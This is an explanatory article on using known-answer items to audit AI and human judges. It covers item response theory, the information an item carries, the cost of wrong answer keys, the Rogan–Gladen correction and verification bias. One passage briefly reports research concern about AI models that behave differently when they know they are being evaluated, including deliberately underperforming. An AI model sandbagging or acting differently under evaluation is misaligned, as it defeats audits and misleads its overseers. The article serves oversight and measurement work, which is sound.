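# Choosing and maintaining known-answer items for audits of AI and human judges

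## What a known-answer item is and how it measures a judge

A known-answer item is a task with a trusted correct answer that an auditor gives to a judge to measure the judge. The judge issues the verdicts under audit and may be an AI model that marks another model's replies right or wrong, a human annotator who labels them, an examiner who grades essays, or a screener who looks at X-ray images of luggage. The item's key is the answer recorded as correct. Different trades call these items gold questions, validity papers or calibration items. Employers in essay marking and baggage screening used them well before anyone tried them on language models.

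Auditors use known-answer items mostly to save expert time. Suppose an AI judge issues 50,000 verdicts in a week and an expert needs ten minutes to check one. Checking them all would take the expert about four years of full-time work. One way to find out how far the verdicts can be trusted without redoing them is to slip 300 known-answer items in among the 50,000, compare the judge's verdicts on those items with the known answers, and use the result to estimate how reliable the rest are.

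AI safety researchers treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as how to make good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills the task needs.

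If volume is the only obstacle to human oversight, an expert can settle any single item, and making keys is a matter of paying for the expert's time. If the system outperforms the expert, nobody can write a key by inspection, and the auditor has to establish the answer another way: by planting an error, building a problem backwards from its solution, or using an outcome that became known later. Bodkin and colleagues think volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts understand. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the harder case as a dependency trap: people would like AI to extend their reach where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, yet confidence in the AI there still depends on human judgment. Known-answer items don't remove that dependence, but they move the human judgment from tens of thousands of verdicts to a few hundred keys, which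 an auditor has time to prepare carefully.

### Scoring the judge

The obvious score, the percentage of known-answer items that the judge gets right, depends on the mix of items, so it can mislead even when every key is correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates to describe a judge that marks each response "correct" or "incorrect". Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it rejects. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, its overall accuracy is 80% on an audit set where half the responses are correct and 88% on a set where nine in ten are. The auditor should keep the two rates separate because overall accuracy can change with the mix of responses even when the judge stays the same.

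With both rates in hand, the auditor can also correct the judge's verdicts on the real work. Let p be the share of responses that the judge passes and t the share that are truly correct. Then

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge above passes 60% of the week's responses, the true share of correct ones is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It can't produce an estimate for a judge that guesses at random, however many verdicts there are, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. Estimates are very unstable for judges only slightly better than that, which is one reason *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the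 judge's sensitivity and specificity next to any corrected figure.

### Two jobs for the same kind of item

An auditor may want to know how accurate a judge is now, or whether this month's results are comparable to last year's. People tend to confuse these two questions because both involve giving a judge items that somebody has already scored.

Educational testing handles raters' accuracy and drift separately. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes how testing programmes measure accuracy by seeding responses that experts have scored into the pool of examinees' responses. Supervisors compare each rater's scores with the experts' and decide whether to retrain the rater, rescore the work or dismiss the rater. To adjust for drift, a later group of raters rescores a sample of responses that an earlier group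 has already scored, and the gap between the two groups' averages sets the size of the correction. This adjustment doesn't use expert scores. According to the Center for Assessment, it typically makes no difference whether the adjustment runs from worse scoring towards better or the other way round, because the aim is only to make the two groups comparable. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, call the rescoring step trend scoring.

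Measuring accuracy and keeping results comparable place different requirements on items. To measure accuracy, the auditor needs correct keys and items that resemble the current work, and can discard each item after one use. To keep results comparable, the auditor needs to reuse some items. Otherwise, if a judge scores 90% in March and 84% in September, the auditor can't tell whether the judge got worse or the items were harder. Testing specialists call the reused items anchor items. Their term for the statistical adjustment that puts scores from different sets of items on one scale is equating, or linking. An anchor item with a wrong key can still be used for comparison, provided that the key stays the same and judges respond to the item as they did before. But each reuse is another opportunity for the item to leak, and an old anchor may represent a kind of work that judges no longer receive.

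### Item response theory

A raw percentage depends on both the judge's ability and the items' difficulty, so a score of 84% might belong to a good judge who met hard items or to a mediocre one who met easy items. Item response theory (IRT), which educational and psychological testers developed from the 1950s onwards, estimates the two separately. Its models calculate the chance of a correct answer from one number for the test taker, called ability and written θ, and a few numbers for the item.

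The same mathematics applies when the test taker is not a student. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) treats each AI grader as a test taker and each student response as an item. The grader answers an item correctly when its grade matches the experts' grade. A difficult item is a response that is hard to grade, regardless of how difficult the original question was.

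The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each item only a difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The judge's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Analysts usually scale ability so that the average test taker sits at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, Harris (1989) puts most difficulties between −3 and +3 on that scale.

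The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A large a makes the curve steep around b, so that the item separates judges just below that level from judges just above it and tells the auditor little about anyone further away. (A practical trap: Harris multiplies a by a constant of 1.7 inside the exponent, and other authors don't. With a = 1, a judge one unit above an item's difficulty has an 85% chance under the one convention and 73% under the other, so an auditor should not carry parameters from one source into another's formula without checking.)

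Both formulas let the chance of success fall to zero for a weak enough judge. That is wrong for a judge who must choose between "correct" and "incorrect", since a coin toss would be right half the time. The three-parameter model therefore adds a lower asymptote, c, a floor that allows for guessing. Harris gives values under 0.3 as typical for examinations; for a two-way verdict 0.5 is the natural starting point. The four-parameter model adds an upper asymptote, d, for the opposite end:

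P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Psychometricians introduced d to allow for careless mistakes by able people. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) interprets it as the probability that an arbitrarily strong AI model agrees with the key. If d is well below 1, the key may be wrong, the item may have no single best answer, or the item may be too hard for even the best models in the sample. Someone has to look at the item to find out which, because the value of d alone isn't enough to tell.

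Here is one judge, with an ability of 1, facing an easy, a middling and a hard item under four versions of the model.

| Item | Difficulty b | One-parameter | Two-parameter, a = 2 | Floor of 0.5, a = 1 | Floor of 0.5 and ceiling of 0.95, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 95% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |
| Middling | 0 | 73% | 88% | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 2 | 27% | 12% | 63% | 62% |

Harris offers two ways to read such a figure. A 27% chance can mean that about 27 out of 100 judges of this ability would get the hard item right, or that this one judge would get about 27 out of 100 similar items right. The guessing floor matters in an audit because it raises the judge's expected score on hard items from 27% to 63%. That looks like modest competence, but if the judge either knows the answer or tosses a coin, more than half of those correct answers are luck.

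The models above all assume that a judge has a single ability, but Harris concedes that real tests seldom if ever meet that condition. A judge may be excellent at checking arithmetic and poor at noticing an invented citation. The models also treat answers to different items as independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for, which is doubtful when several items come from the same source. Cong and colleagues handle this by adding a term for each grader on each question. A judge that awards marks on a scale needs a version of IRT with more than two outcomes. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one to test whether an AI judge keeps measuring the same way when the wording of its prompt varies.

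The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. If an analyst fits the model separately to March's and September's data, the two scales may not line up, so a judge at 0.8 in March and 1.1 in September has not necessarily improved. The analyst can align the scales using anchor items that appear in both sets.

### Three things called calibration

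Item calibration is the process of estimating the parameters a, b, c and d from many test takers' responses. It requires more test takers than most auditors have. Harris cites minimums of roughly 1,000 examinees for a general-purpose estimation program of the 1980s and 200 for one that fitted only the Rasch model. The estimates also depend on who answered. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) caution in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that their item parameters are specific to the group of AI models they tested, and that future models will need a fresh calibration.

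"Calibration" also has other meanings, and the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, the American testing organisation, warns that the meaning depends on the context. In essay marking, it means checking that a scorer applies the standard correctly. ETS has trainee raters score "calibration responses" with known scores before it lets them score real tests. The "calibration dataset" of Lee and colleagues belongs with this usage, because it is a set of known-answer items for estimating a judge's error rates and involves no item parameters.

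In machine learning, calibration usually concerns confidence. A judge is well calibrated in that sense if, among the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A judge can be inaccurate and well calibrated, so long as it is suitably unsure of itself. An auditor could measure this with known-answer items too, but it is a separate property from accuracy and has nothing to do with the difficulty of items. (The National Council on Measurement in Education adds one more usage in NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, for a way of relating scores on two tests that differ in reliability. "Linking" is the safer word for that.)

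### Whether performance carries over

Every inference from known-answer items to the rest of the work needs one assumption: the judge behaves on the known-answer items as it does on the others. Lee and colleagues state it formally. Given the true label of a response, the probability of each verdict is the same in the audit set as in the real work:

Pr(verdict | truth) in the audit set = Pr(verdict | truth) in the real work

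The correction formula still holds when half the responses in the audit set are wrong but only a tenth of the week's work is. Lee and colleagues expect such mismatches because people assemble calibration sets in advance to study a judge's errors, while real work arrives in batches of varying quality.

The assumption fails if the wrong responses in the audit set are easier to spot than the wrong responses in the work. Under the one-parameter model, the judge in the table gets 95% of easy items right and 27% of hard ones, so an auditor who happened to pick easy items would report 95%. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that evaluators run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets. That is a fair reason to expect the judge to be the same, but not to expect the items to be equally difficult. They also mention a looser version, in which the error rates may vary with other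 features of a response, such as its length or style, as long as the analysis accounts for them. Difficulty would be an obvious feature to add, but IRT estimates difficulty from right and wrong answers, and nobody knows which answers were right in the unkeyed work.

The assumption can fail because the key is wrong or because the item has no single right answer. If one key in twenty is wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, and the better the judge, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are errors in the key. A judge that has learned the same mistake as the key is marked correct for repeating it. Land and Bikel describe benchmark publishers who freeze their labels at release and builders of later benchmarks who copy those labels, including the errors.

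The measurement can also fail because the judge recognises the item. A judge that has already seen the item or its key, a problem called leakage, will score better than it should. A judge that only suspects a test may do better or worse than usual. For example, a human screener who suspects that an image was planted may examine it more carefully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are concerned with AI models that behave differently because they know they are being evaluated, including models that underperform on purpose.

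A known-answer item may also be unlike the real work. NCME uses the term construct underrepresentation for a test that fails to capture important aspects of what it ought to measure. Known-answer items seem especially prone to this because an item usually gets a trusted key when experts agree on the answer, a program can check it, or somebody has planted a flaw. These methods tend to leave out long, odd and contested cases, which are probably the ones the judge gets wrong most often. A judge might also catch one AI model's mistakes and miss another's, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats sharing one calibration set across several models as a choice that needs a justification each time. An auditor can make the items more representative by drawing them at random from the real work and paying experts to key them, though the experts won't be able to agree on some.

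## What theory says about difficulty, certainty and the number of items

An auditor can't distinguish two good judges with items that both always get right, so some known-answer items have to be hard. But experts disagree more on hard items, and the keys are more often wrong. The auditor can use item response theory to measure how much difficulty helps to distinguish judges, and a small extension of it to measure how much of that benefit is lost to wrong keys.

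### The information in one item

Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much an observation narrows down something unknown. For an item that a judge gets either right or wrong, the information about the judge's ability θ is

I(θ) = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

where P is the judge's chance of a correct answer. The slope is the rate at which P rises with ability. If it is steep, a slightly better judge would do noticeably better on the item. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, in other words the noise. In the two-parameter model the slope works out at aP(1 − P), so

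I(θ) = a²P²(1 − P)² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the judge's ability equals the item's difficulty. An item with a discrimination of 1 then carries 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 when the judge has a 90% chance of getting it right.

The total information from a set of items is the sum of the information from each, provided that the answers are independent once ability is accounted for. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) uses this property to design a test item by item for the range of ability that matters. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3, on a scale where judges typically differ by about 1, an auditor needs 45 items whose difficulty exactly matches the judge's ability, or 124 items that the judge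 gets right 90% of the time.

Most existing AI benchmarks are too easy for this purpose. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 AI models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3. With a discrimination of 1, an item two units below the judge's level provides 0.105 units of information, less than half of what an item at the judge's level would. Information falls faster when discrimination is higher, and with a discrimination of 2 it drops from 1.0 at the judge's level to 0.07 two units away. A highly discriminating item is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who has only a vague idea of how good the judge is.

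Guessing changes the ability level at which an item is most informative. *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) points to a separate formula for this peak in models with a floor or a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer. If a judge can guess at random on a yes/no item, the floor is 0.5. With that floor and a discrimination of 1, an item is most informative about judges whose ability is 0.48 above its difficulty, who get it right 81% of the time. Its information at that point is only 0.09. So a yes/no item that the judge answers correctly half the time is a bad choice if the judge is guessing.

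All of this concerns placing a judge on an ability scale. An auditor who instead wants to estimate the judge's error rate on this week's work needs items that resemble that work, including its many easy cases, even if those cases reveal little about the judge's ability.

### What a wrong key costs

Let e be the key error rate, and suppose for the moment that wrong keys fall at random. With a yes/no verdict, the judge matches the key in two ways: it is right and the key is right, or it is wrong and the key is wrong too. The chance of a match is

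M = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With an open answer, such as a number or a name, a wrong judge will rarely hit on the same wrong answer as the key, so the chance of a match is only about (1 − e)P. Both are special cases of the four-parameter model. The yes/no version has a floor of e and a ceiling of 1 − e, and the open-answer version has the same ceiling and no floor. The information in a yes/no item becomes

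I = (1 − 2e)²a²P²(1 − P)² / (M(1 − M))

and in an open-answer item it becomes

I = (1 − e)a²P(1 − P)² / (1 − (1 − e)P)

Here are the values for a = 1. "On target" means P = 0.5 and "easy" means P = 0.9.

| Key error rate | Yes/no, on target | Yes/no, easy | Open answer, on target | Open answer, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 2% | 0.230 | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.075 |
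| 5% | 0.203 | 0.054 | 0.226 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.205 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.017 |

Easy yes/no items with 2% of their keys wrong carry nearly twice as much information as contested items at the judge's level with 30% wrong (0.073 against 0.04). The two kinds are equally informative when about 23% of the contested items' keys are wrong. If the judge can guess, so that its chance of being right never drops below one half, that figure falls to about 18%.

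With open answers, the contested items are still better for ranking judges, by 0.135 to 0.075, and would remain so until more than half of their keys were wrong. On a yes/no item, a judge that answers wrongly will match a wrong key, so a match is weak evidence that the judge is right. On an open-answer item, a judge that matches the key is nearly always right, unless it tends to make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. But even a perfect judge would score only 70% on the contested items, so the raw score can't be read as accuracy and the items are bad for certifying a judge.

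Wrong keys also remove a larger share of the information from easy items. At a key error rate of 5%, an on-target yes/no item loses 19% of its information and an easy one loses 39%. A good judge seldom misses an easy item, so a few wrong keys are enough to obscure the real misses. An auditor who chooses easy items because their keys are more certain should therefore still check that the keys are correct.

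### Known error rates and wrong keys that stay wrong

These figures assume that the auditor knows e, the share of keys that are wrong, and that wrong keys fall at random. The auditor can then calculate a judge's accuracy on yes/no items from its match rate M, using P = (M − e) / (1 − 2e). If a judge matches 86% of keys and 5% of the keys are wrong, the judge is right (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 90% of the time. Wrong keys only make this estimate less precise, and using more items will fix that.

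More answers to the same item will not fix a wrong key. Suppose an auditor gives a judge the same 20 yes/no items every month for a year, and one of the keys is wrong. A perfect judge scores 19 out of 20 every month. After a year, the judge has matched the key on 228 of 240 answers, or 95%, with the usual margin of error of about 3 points. That interval excludes the true value of 100%, and another year of data would only narrow it. If the auditor had instead drawn 20 fresh items each month from a large pool with a known key error rate of 5%, the match rate would still have been about 95%, but the formula above would have corrected it to 100%.

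A wrong key does more damage when the auditor uses the item to track change. A fixed wrong key can still be used for comparisons as long as judges respond to the item as before, but an improving judge's responses change. If its chance of giving the correct verdict on a yes/no item rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of matching the wrong key falls from 30% to 10%, and the judge appears to get worse. An analyst with answers from many judges might notice that the strong ones do worst on the item, but an auditor with only one judge can't make that comparison.

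Real errors in answer keys probably fall between these cases. They cluster on hard items and in particular subjects, so correcting every item by the pool's average error rate will overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

### How many items it takes to certify a low error rate

A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get 59 independent items right in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If a judge does this, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such items is below 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 correct answers in a row. These figures follow the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/n after n trials without the event.

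Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, applied the rule of three to successes instead of errors. The automatic quality gate on a company's food-ordering agent had caught none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed in 100 conversations. Under the rule, the gate's true catch rate for such defects was at most about 13%.

An unbroken run is a fragile standard, because one wrong key ends it. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a perfect judge matches all 59 with probability 0.98⁵⁹, about 30%. In seven audits out of ten, the auditor would fail a judge that made no mistakes. Allowing some misses helps, at the price of a longer test. Each row below certifies a mismatch rate under 5% with 95% confidence:

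| Misses allowed | Items needed | Chance that a perfect judge passes, with 2% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

The auditor might instead recheck the key whenever the judge disagrees with it. A perfect judge then loses no points to errors in the key, and the rechecking takes little work because there are few disagreements. But the auditor never rechecks the items where the judge agreed with a wrong key, so this procedure can only raise the judge's score. The auditor should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

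Short tests produce very uncertain scores even when the answer key is perfect. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, estimate a crowd worker's accuracy as c/n, where c is the number of correct answers to n control questions (their term for known-answer items). The estimated variance of that score is c(n − c) / (n²(n − 1)), so a worker who gets 9 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In simulations with ten control questions per worker, Li and Liu were slightly better at picking the best workers from a pool when they penalised uncertain scores than when they used the scores alone.

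Their variance formula gives a worker who scores 10 out of 10 an estimated variance of zero, as though the score were certain, but ten correct answers rule out only error rates above about 26%. The same problem arises with a baggage screener who has seen only a few planted images.

### The square-root rule

Crowdsourcing researchers have also asked how many control questions a worker should get. The usual answer is the square root of the number of questions that the worker answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) repeats this as a rule of thumb. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) derived it for a rather different task from auditing one judge.

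Liu and colleagues imagine many workers estimating quantities such as prices. Each worker has a constant bias plus random noise with variance σ². Each answers ℓ questions, of which k are control questions and the rest are targets, whose answers the organiser wants to learn. The organiser works out each worker's bias from the control questions, subtracts it from that worker's other answers, and averages the results. If r workers answer each target, the expected squared error is

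(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

Averaging over r workers divides the noise by r. The 1/k term is there because k control questions give only a noisy estimate of each worker's bias. Each extra control question shrinks this term but uses an answer that could have gone to a target, so r is proportional to ℓ − k. The organiser therefore has to minimise (1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k), and for large ℓ the best k is close to √ℓ.

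For ℓ = 100, the best number of control questions per worker is 9. The error changes little near 9 but rises steeply at the extremes. One control question per worker gives about the same error as fifty, and both errors are roughly 65% higher than with nine. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their biases, the best k rises to about √(3ℓ), and the exact formula gives 15 for ℓ = 100. This extension holds only when r and k are both large.

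The rule changes when the organiser also scores workers by how well they agree with one another on the targets. The best k is then about ℓ/√N, where N is the number of targets, so with thousands of targets one control question per worker may be enough. This result depends heavily on having the right model of the workers. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but analysed the answers with a model that assumed no bias, the agreement-based method needed almost half of all questions to be control questions and still did worse than the simpler method. An auditor of AI judges should expect the same problem, because models trained on similar data may well share biases, and they could then agree on wrong answers and be scored as accurate.

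The square-root rule did reasonably well on real data. It closely matched the best k for 386 people predicting point differences in American football games. It gave too low a k for 155 students guessing the prices of household goods, who all tended to guess low, but this reduced accuracy only slightly. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that the analysis gives every worker the same number of questions, when in practice a few crowd workers do most of the tasks and most do very few. Liu and his co-authors replied that the results should extend to uneven workloads, and that they had since found a square-root rule for multiple-choice answers too, with a constant that depends on the model.

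A more basic objection to using the rule in audits is that it minimises the error in the pooled answers, whereas an auditor wants to know how good one judge is. The precision of the auditor's estimate depends on the number of known-answer items and hardly at all on the amount of other work. For a judge that issues 400 verdicts, the rule prescribes 20 known-answer items, which would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 13 points either way. That may be precise enough for weighting one vote among many, but not for deciding whether to trust the judge.

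The scarce resource also differs between human workers and AI judges. Human workers' time is limited, so each control question takes the place of a target question. An AI judge can answer another thousand items for next to nothing, so the auditor is limited instead by the cost of making trustworthy keys. For 50,000 verdicts the rule gives 224 items, which isn't an absurd number, but its reasoning has little to do with why an auditor might want that many.

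### Correcting the judge's reported rate

Lee and colleagues show that if a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, its pass rate is too high when less than 75% of the work is correct and too low when more than 75% is. The pass rate also understates differences, rising by only 6 percentage points when the true share of correct responses rises by 10.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), undoes both effects. The earlier example, in which it turned a pass rate of 60% into a true rate of 50%, treated the judge's two rates as known, whereas an auditor has only estimates of them from known-answer items. With n verdicts on real work, m₁ known-answer items that are truly correct and m₀ that are truly incorrect, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

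[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Take 50,000 verdicts and 300 known-answer items, half of them truly correct. The three terms in the brackets come to 0.000005, 0.00035 and 0.00015. Dividing their sum by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so the corrected rate is 50% with an interval from about 43% to 57%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 items, and another million verdicts would not noticeably reduce it. (The known-answer items themselves should stay out of p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample behaviour on the assumption that the two samples are independent.)

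An obvious alternative is to forget the judge, draw 300 responses at random from the week's work and have an expert key them. With the same numbers this gives a tighter answer:

| What the auditor does with 300 expert keys | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then corrects its pass rate | ±7.3 |
| Keys a random sample of the week's work and ignores the judge | ±5.7 |
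| Keys the same random sample and uses it to estimate the judge's average error | ±5.0 |

The last row is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. The auditor takes the judge's pass rate on all the work and adds the average gap between key and verdict in the random sample.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the expert's random sample. If half the work is correct and the judge's two rates are equal, both rates have to exceed about 85%. They tried seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, and none was good enough, although one judge was good enough on another benchmark.

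In return, the correction lets auditors use one set of known-answer items for many weeks, as long as the judge keeps making errors at the same rates. This is possible because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of responses that are correct. A random sample describes only the week it came from, and prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the share of correct responses in the sample differs from the share in the work.

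The best mix of items depends on what the auditor wants to know. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, followed by more items of whichever type contributes more uncertainty to the corrected rate. When half the work is correct, this hardly improves on an even split. When 95% is correct, the ideal split of 300 items is about 278 correct and 22 incorrect, which narrows the interval around the corrected rate by roughly a quarter. But with only 22 incorrect responses, the auditor would know the judge's specificity to within about 19 points either way. That split is close to the worst choice for an auditor whose main worry is that the judge accepts incorrect work.

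The correction can be unreliable when the numbers are small. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on the single false positive among the 32 uninfected people. With no false positives it would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative.

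Audits of AI systems also have trouble when they use few known-answer items. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's two rates on a film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 known-answer items for each of two systems, and the interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −15 to +20 points.

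Impossible values can also mean that somebody put the wrong quantity into the formula. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports that the correction pushed 30 of 35 scores for AI judges above 100%. For 28 of them the whole confidence interval lay above 100%, which rules out chance. The likely reason is that the scores were the judges' own accuracies, whereas the formula takes a pass rate. If a judge is right 85% of the time on both kinds of item, entering 0.85 as p gives (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1), which is 1, and the same happens with any accuracy above 50% that is equal for both kinds.

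*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula more defensibly. It used an AI classifier to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. On known pairs, the classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get intervals, the analysts redrew the reviewed papers and the two error rates 10,000 times and applied the formula each time. They still had to assume that the classifier's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

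That assumption is riskiest when an auditor uses one set of items to compare two AI models. Suppose that half of each model's responses are correct and the judge passes 90% of the correct ones. The judge rejects 70% of model A's mistakes but only 50% of model B's, because B's are more plausible. It therefore passes 60% of A's responses and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 50% for A and 67% for B, which widens the gap between two equally good models from 10 points to 17.

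*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and to 1.09, barely better than guessing, for another's. A comparison of models in biology that used the same sensitivity and specificity for each gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. More known-answer items would have made this wrong result look more certain.

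### Items drawn only from flagged outputs

A set of known-answer items built from outputs that a judge has flagged contains the judge's false alarms and correct flags, but none of its misses. These outputs are a tempting source because experts have often reviewed them already and established the right answers.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive screening result go on to a definitive test and most of the others don't. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

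| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Judging the scan only on biopsied patients reverses its apparent strengths and weaknesses. Among those patients, it caught 50 of the 55 who were diseased (91%) and cleared 35 of the 60 who were healthy (58%), so it looks sensitive but prone to false alarms. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients. After scaling up, the 5 diseased patients with normal scans become 50, and the 50 diseased patients with abnormal scans become 67. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 diseased patients (57%) and cleared 91% of the healthy.

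*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s in which 26% had this bias without their authors noticing. The usual advice is to weight the cases as above, which is valid if only the scan result influenced who got a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that even then the result depends on a few patients. If 2 of the 40 patients had been diseased instead of 5, the corrected catch rate would be 77%, and if none had been, it would be 100%. In their simulations, a screening study that verified 10% of its 5,000 participants measured the test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a fully verified study of 100.

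Suppose an AI judge flags 2,000 of 50,000 outputs. An expert checks 200 of the flagged outputs and finds that 150 are bad, then checks a random 300 of the rest and finds that 3 are bad. That implies the judge caught about 1,500 bad outputs and missed 480, a catch rate of 76%. But 3 out of 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be as low as 52% or as high as 94%. Without those 300 checks, the auditor would have no evidence of any misses. Most of an auditor's extra checking should therefore go to the outputs that the judge passed.

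The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied is an extreme case. Its gate flagged nothing in the 100 conversations with 23 confirmed defects, so there were no flagged outputs to audit. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct for the missed defects either, because a flag rate of zero gives a corrected defect rate of zero or less for any judge that does better than chance. In an earlier batch of 381 conversations, the gate fired 121 times, always because the agent had returned no response, so an audit set built from those flags would have contained only crashes. The AI judge behind the gate had written notes about many of the real defects, but the gate did not use its notes or its scores.

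Pooling the flags of several judges narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares ways of finding the relevant papers for a literature review. Experts verified the candidates from four workflows, some human and some using AI, so a relevant paper that all four missed could not count against any of them. A later run with another AI model kept 13 records that none of the four had put forward, and nobody established whether those 13 belonged in the review.

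An auditor who has too few known misses can plant errors in good outputs. The answer key is then set in advance and doesn't depend on what any judge flagged, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used AI models to insert mistakes into scientific papers and to check the insertions, and acknowledges that the results may be biased towards the kind of mistake that AI reviewers notice. The answer keys were also uncertain, since only 82.5% of the planted errors in a manually checked sample were valid.

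## Audits of published answer keys

Public AI benchmarks are large collections of known-answer items, and experts wrote or approved many of their keys. When other people rechecked some of the most widely used benchmarks, they often found far more wrong keys than the 2% or 5% in the calculations above.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. The organisers rejected questions that leading AI models could answer, then put the rest through two rounds of human review (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

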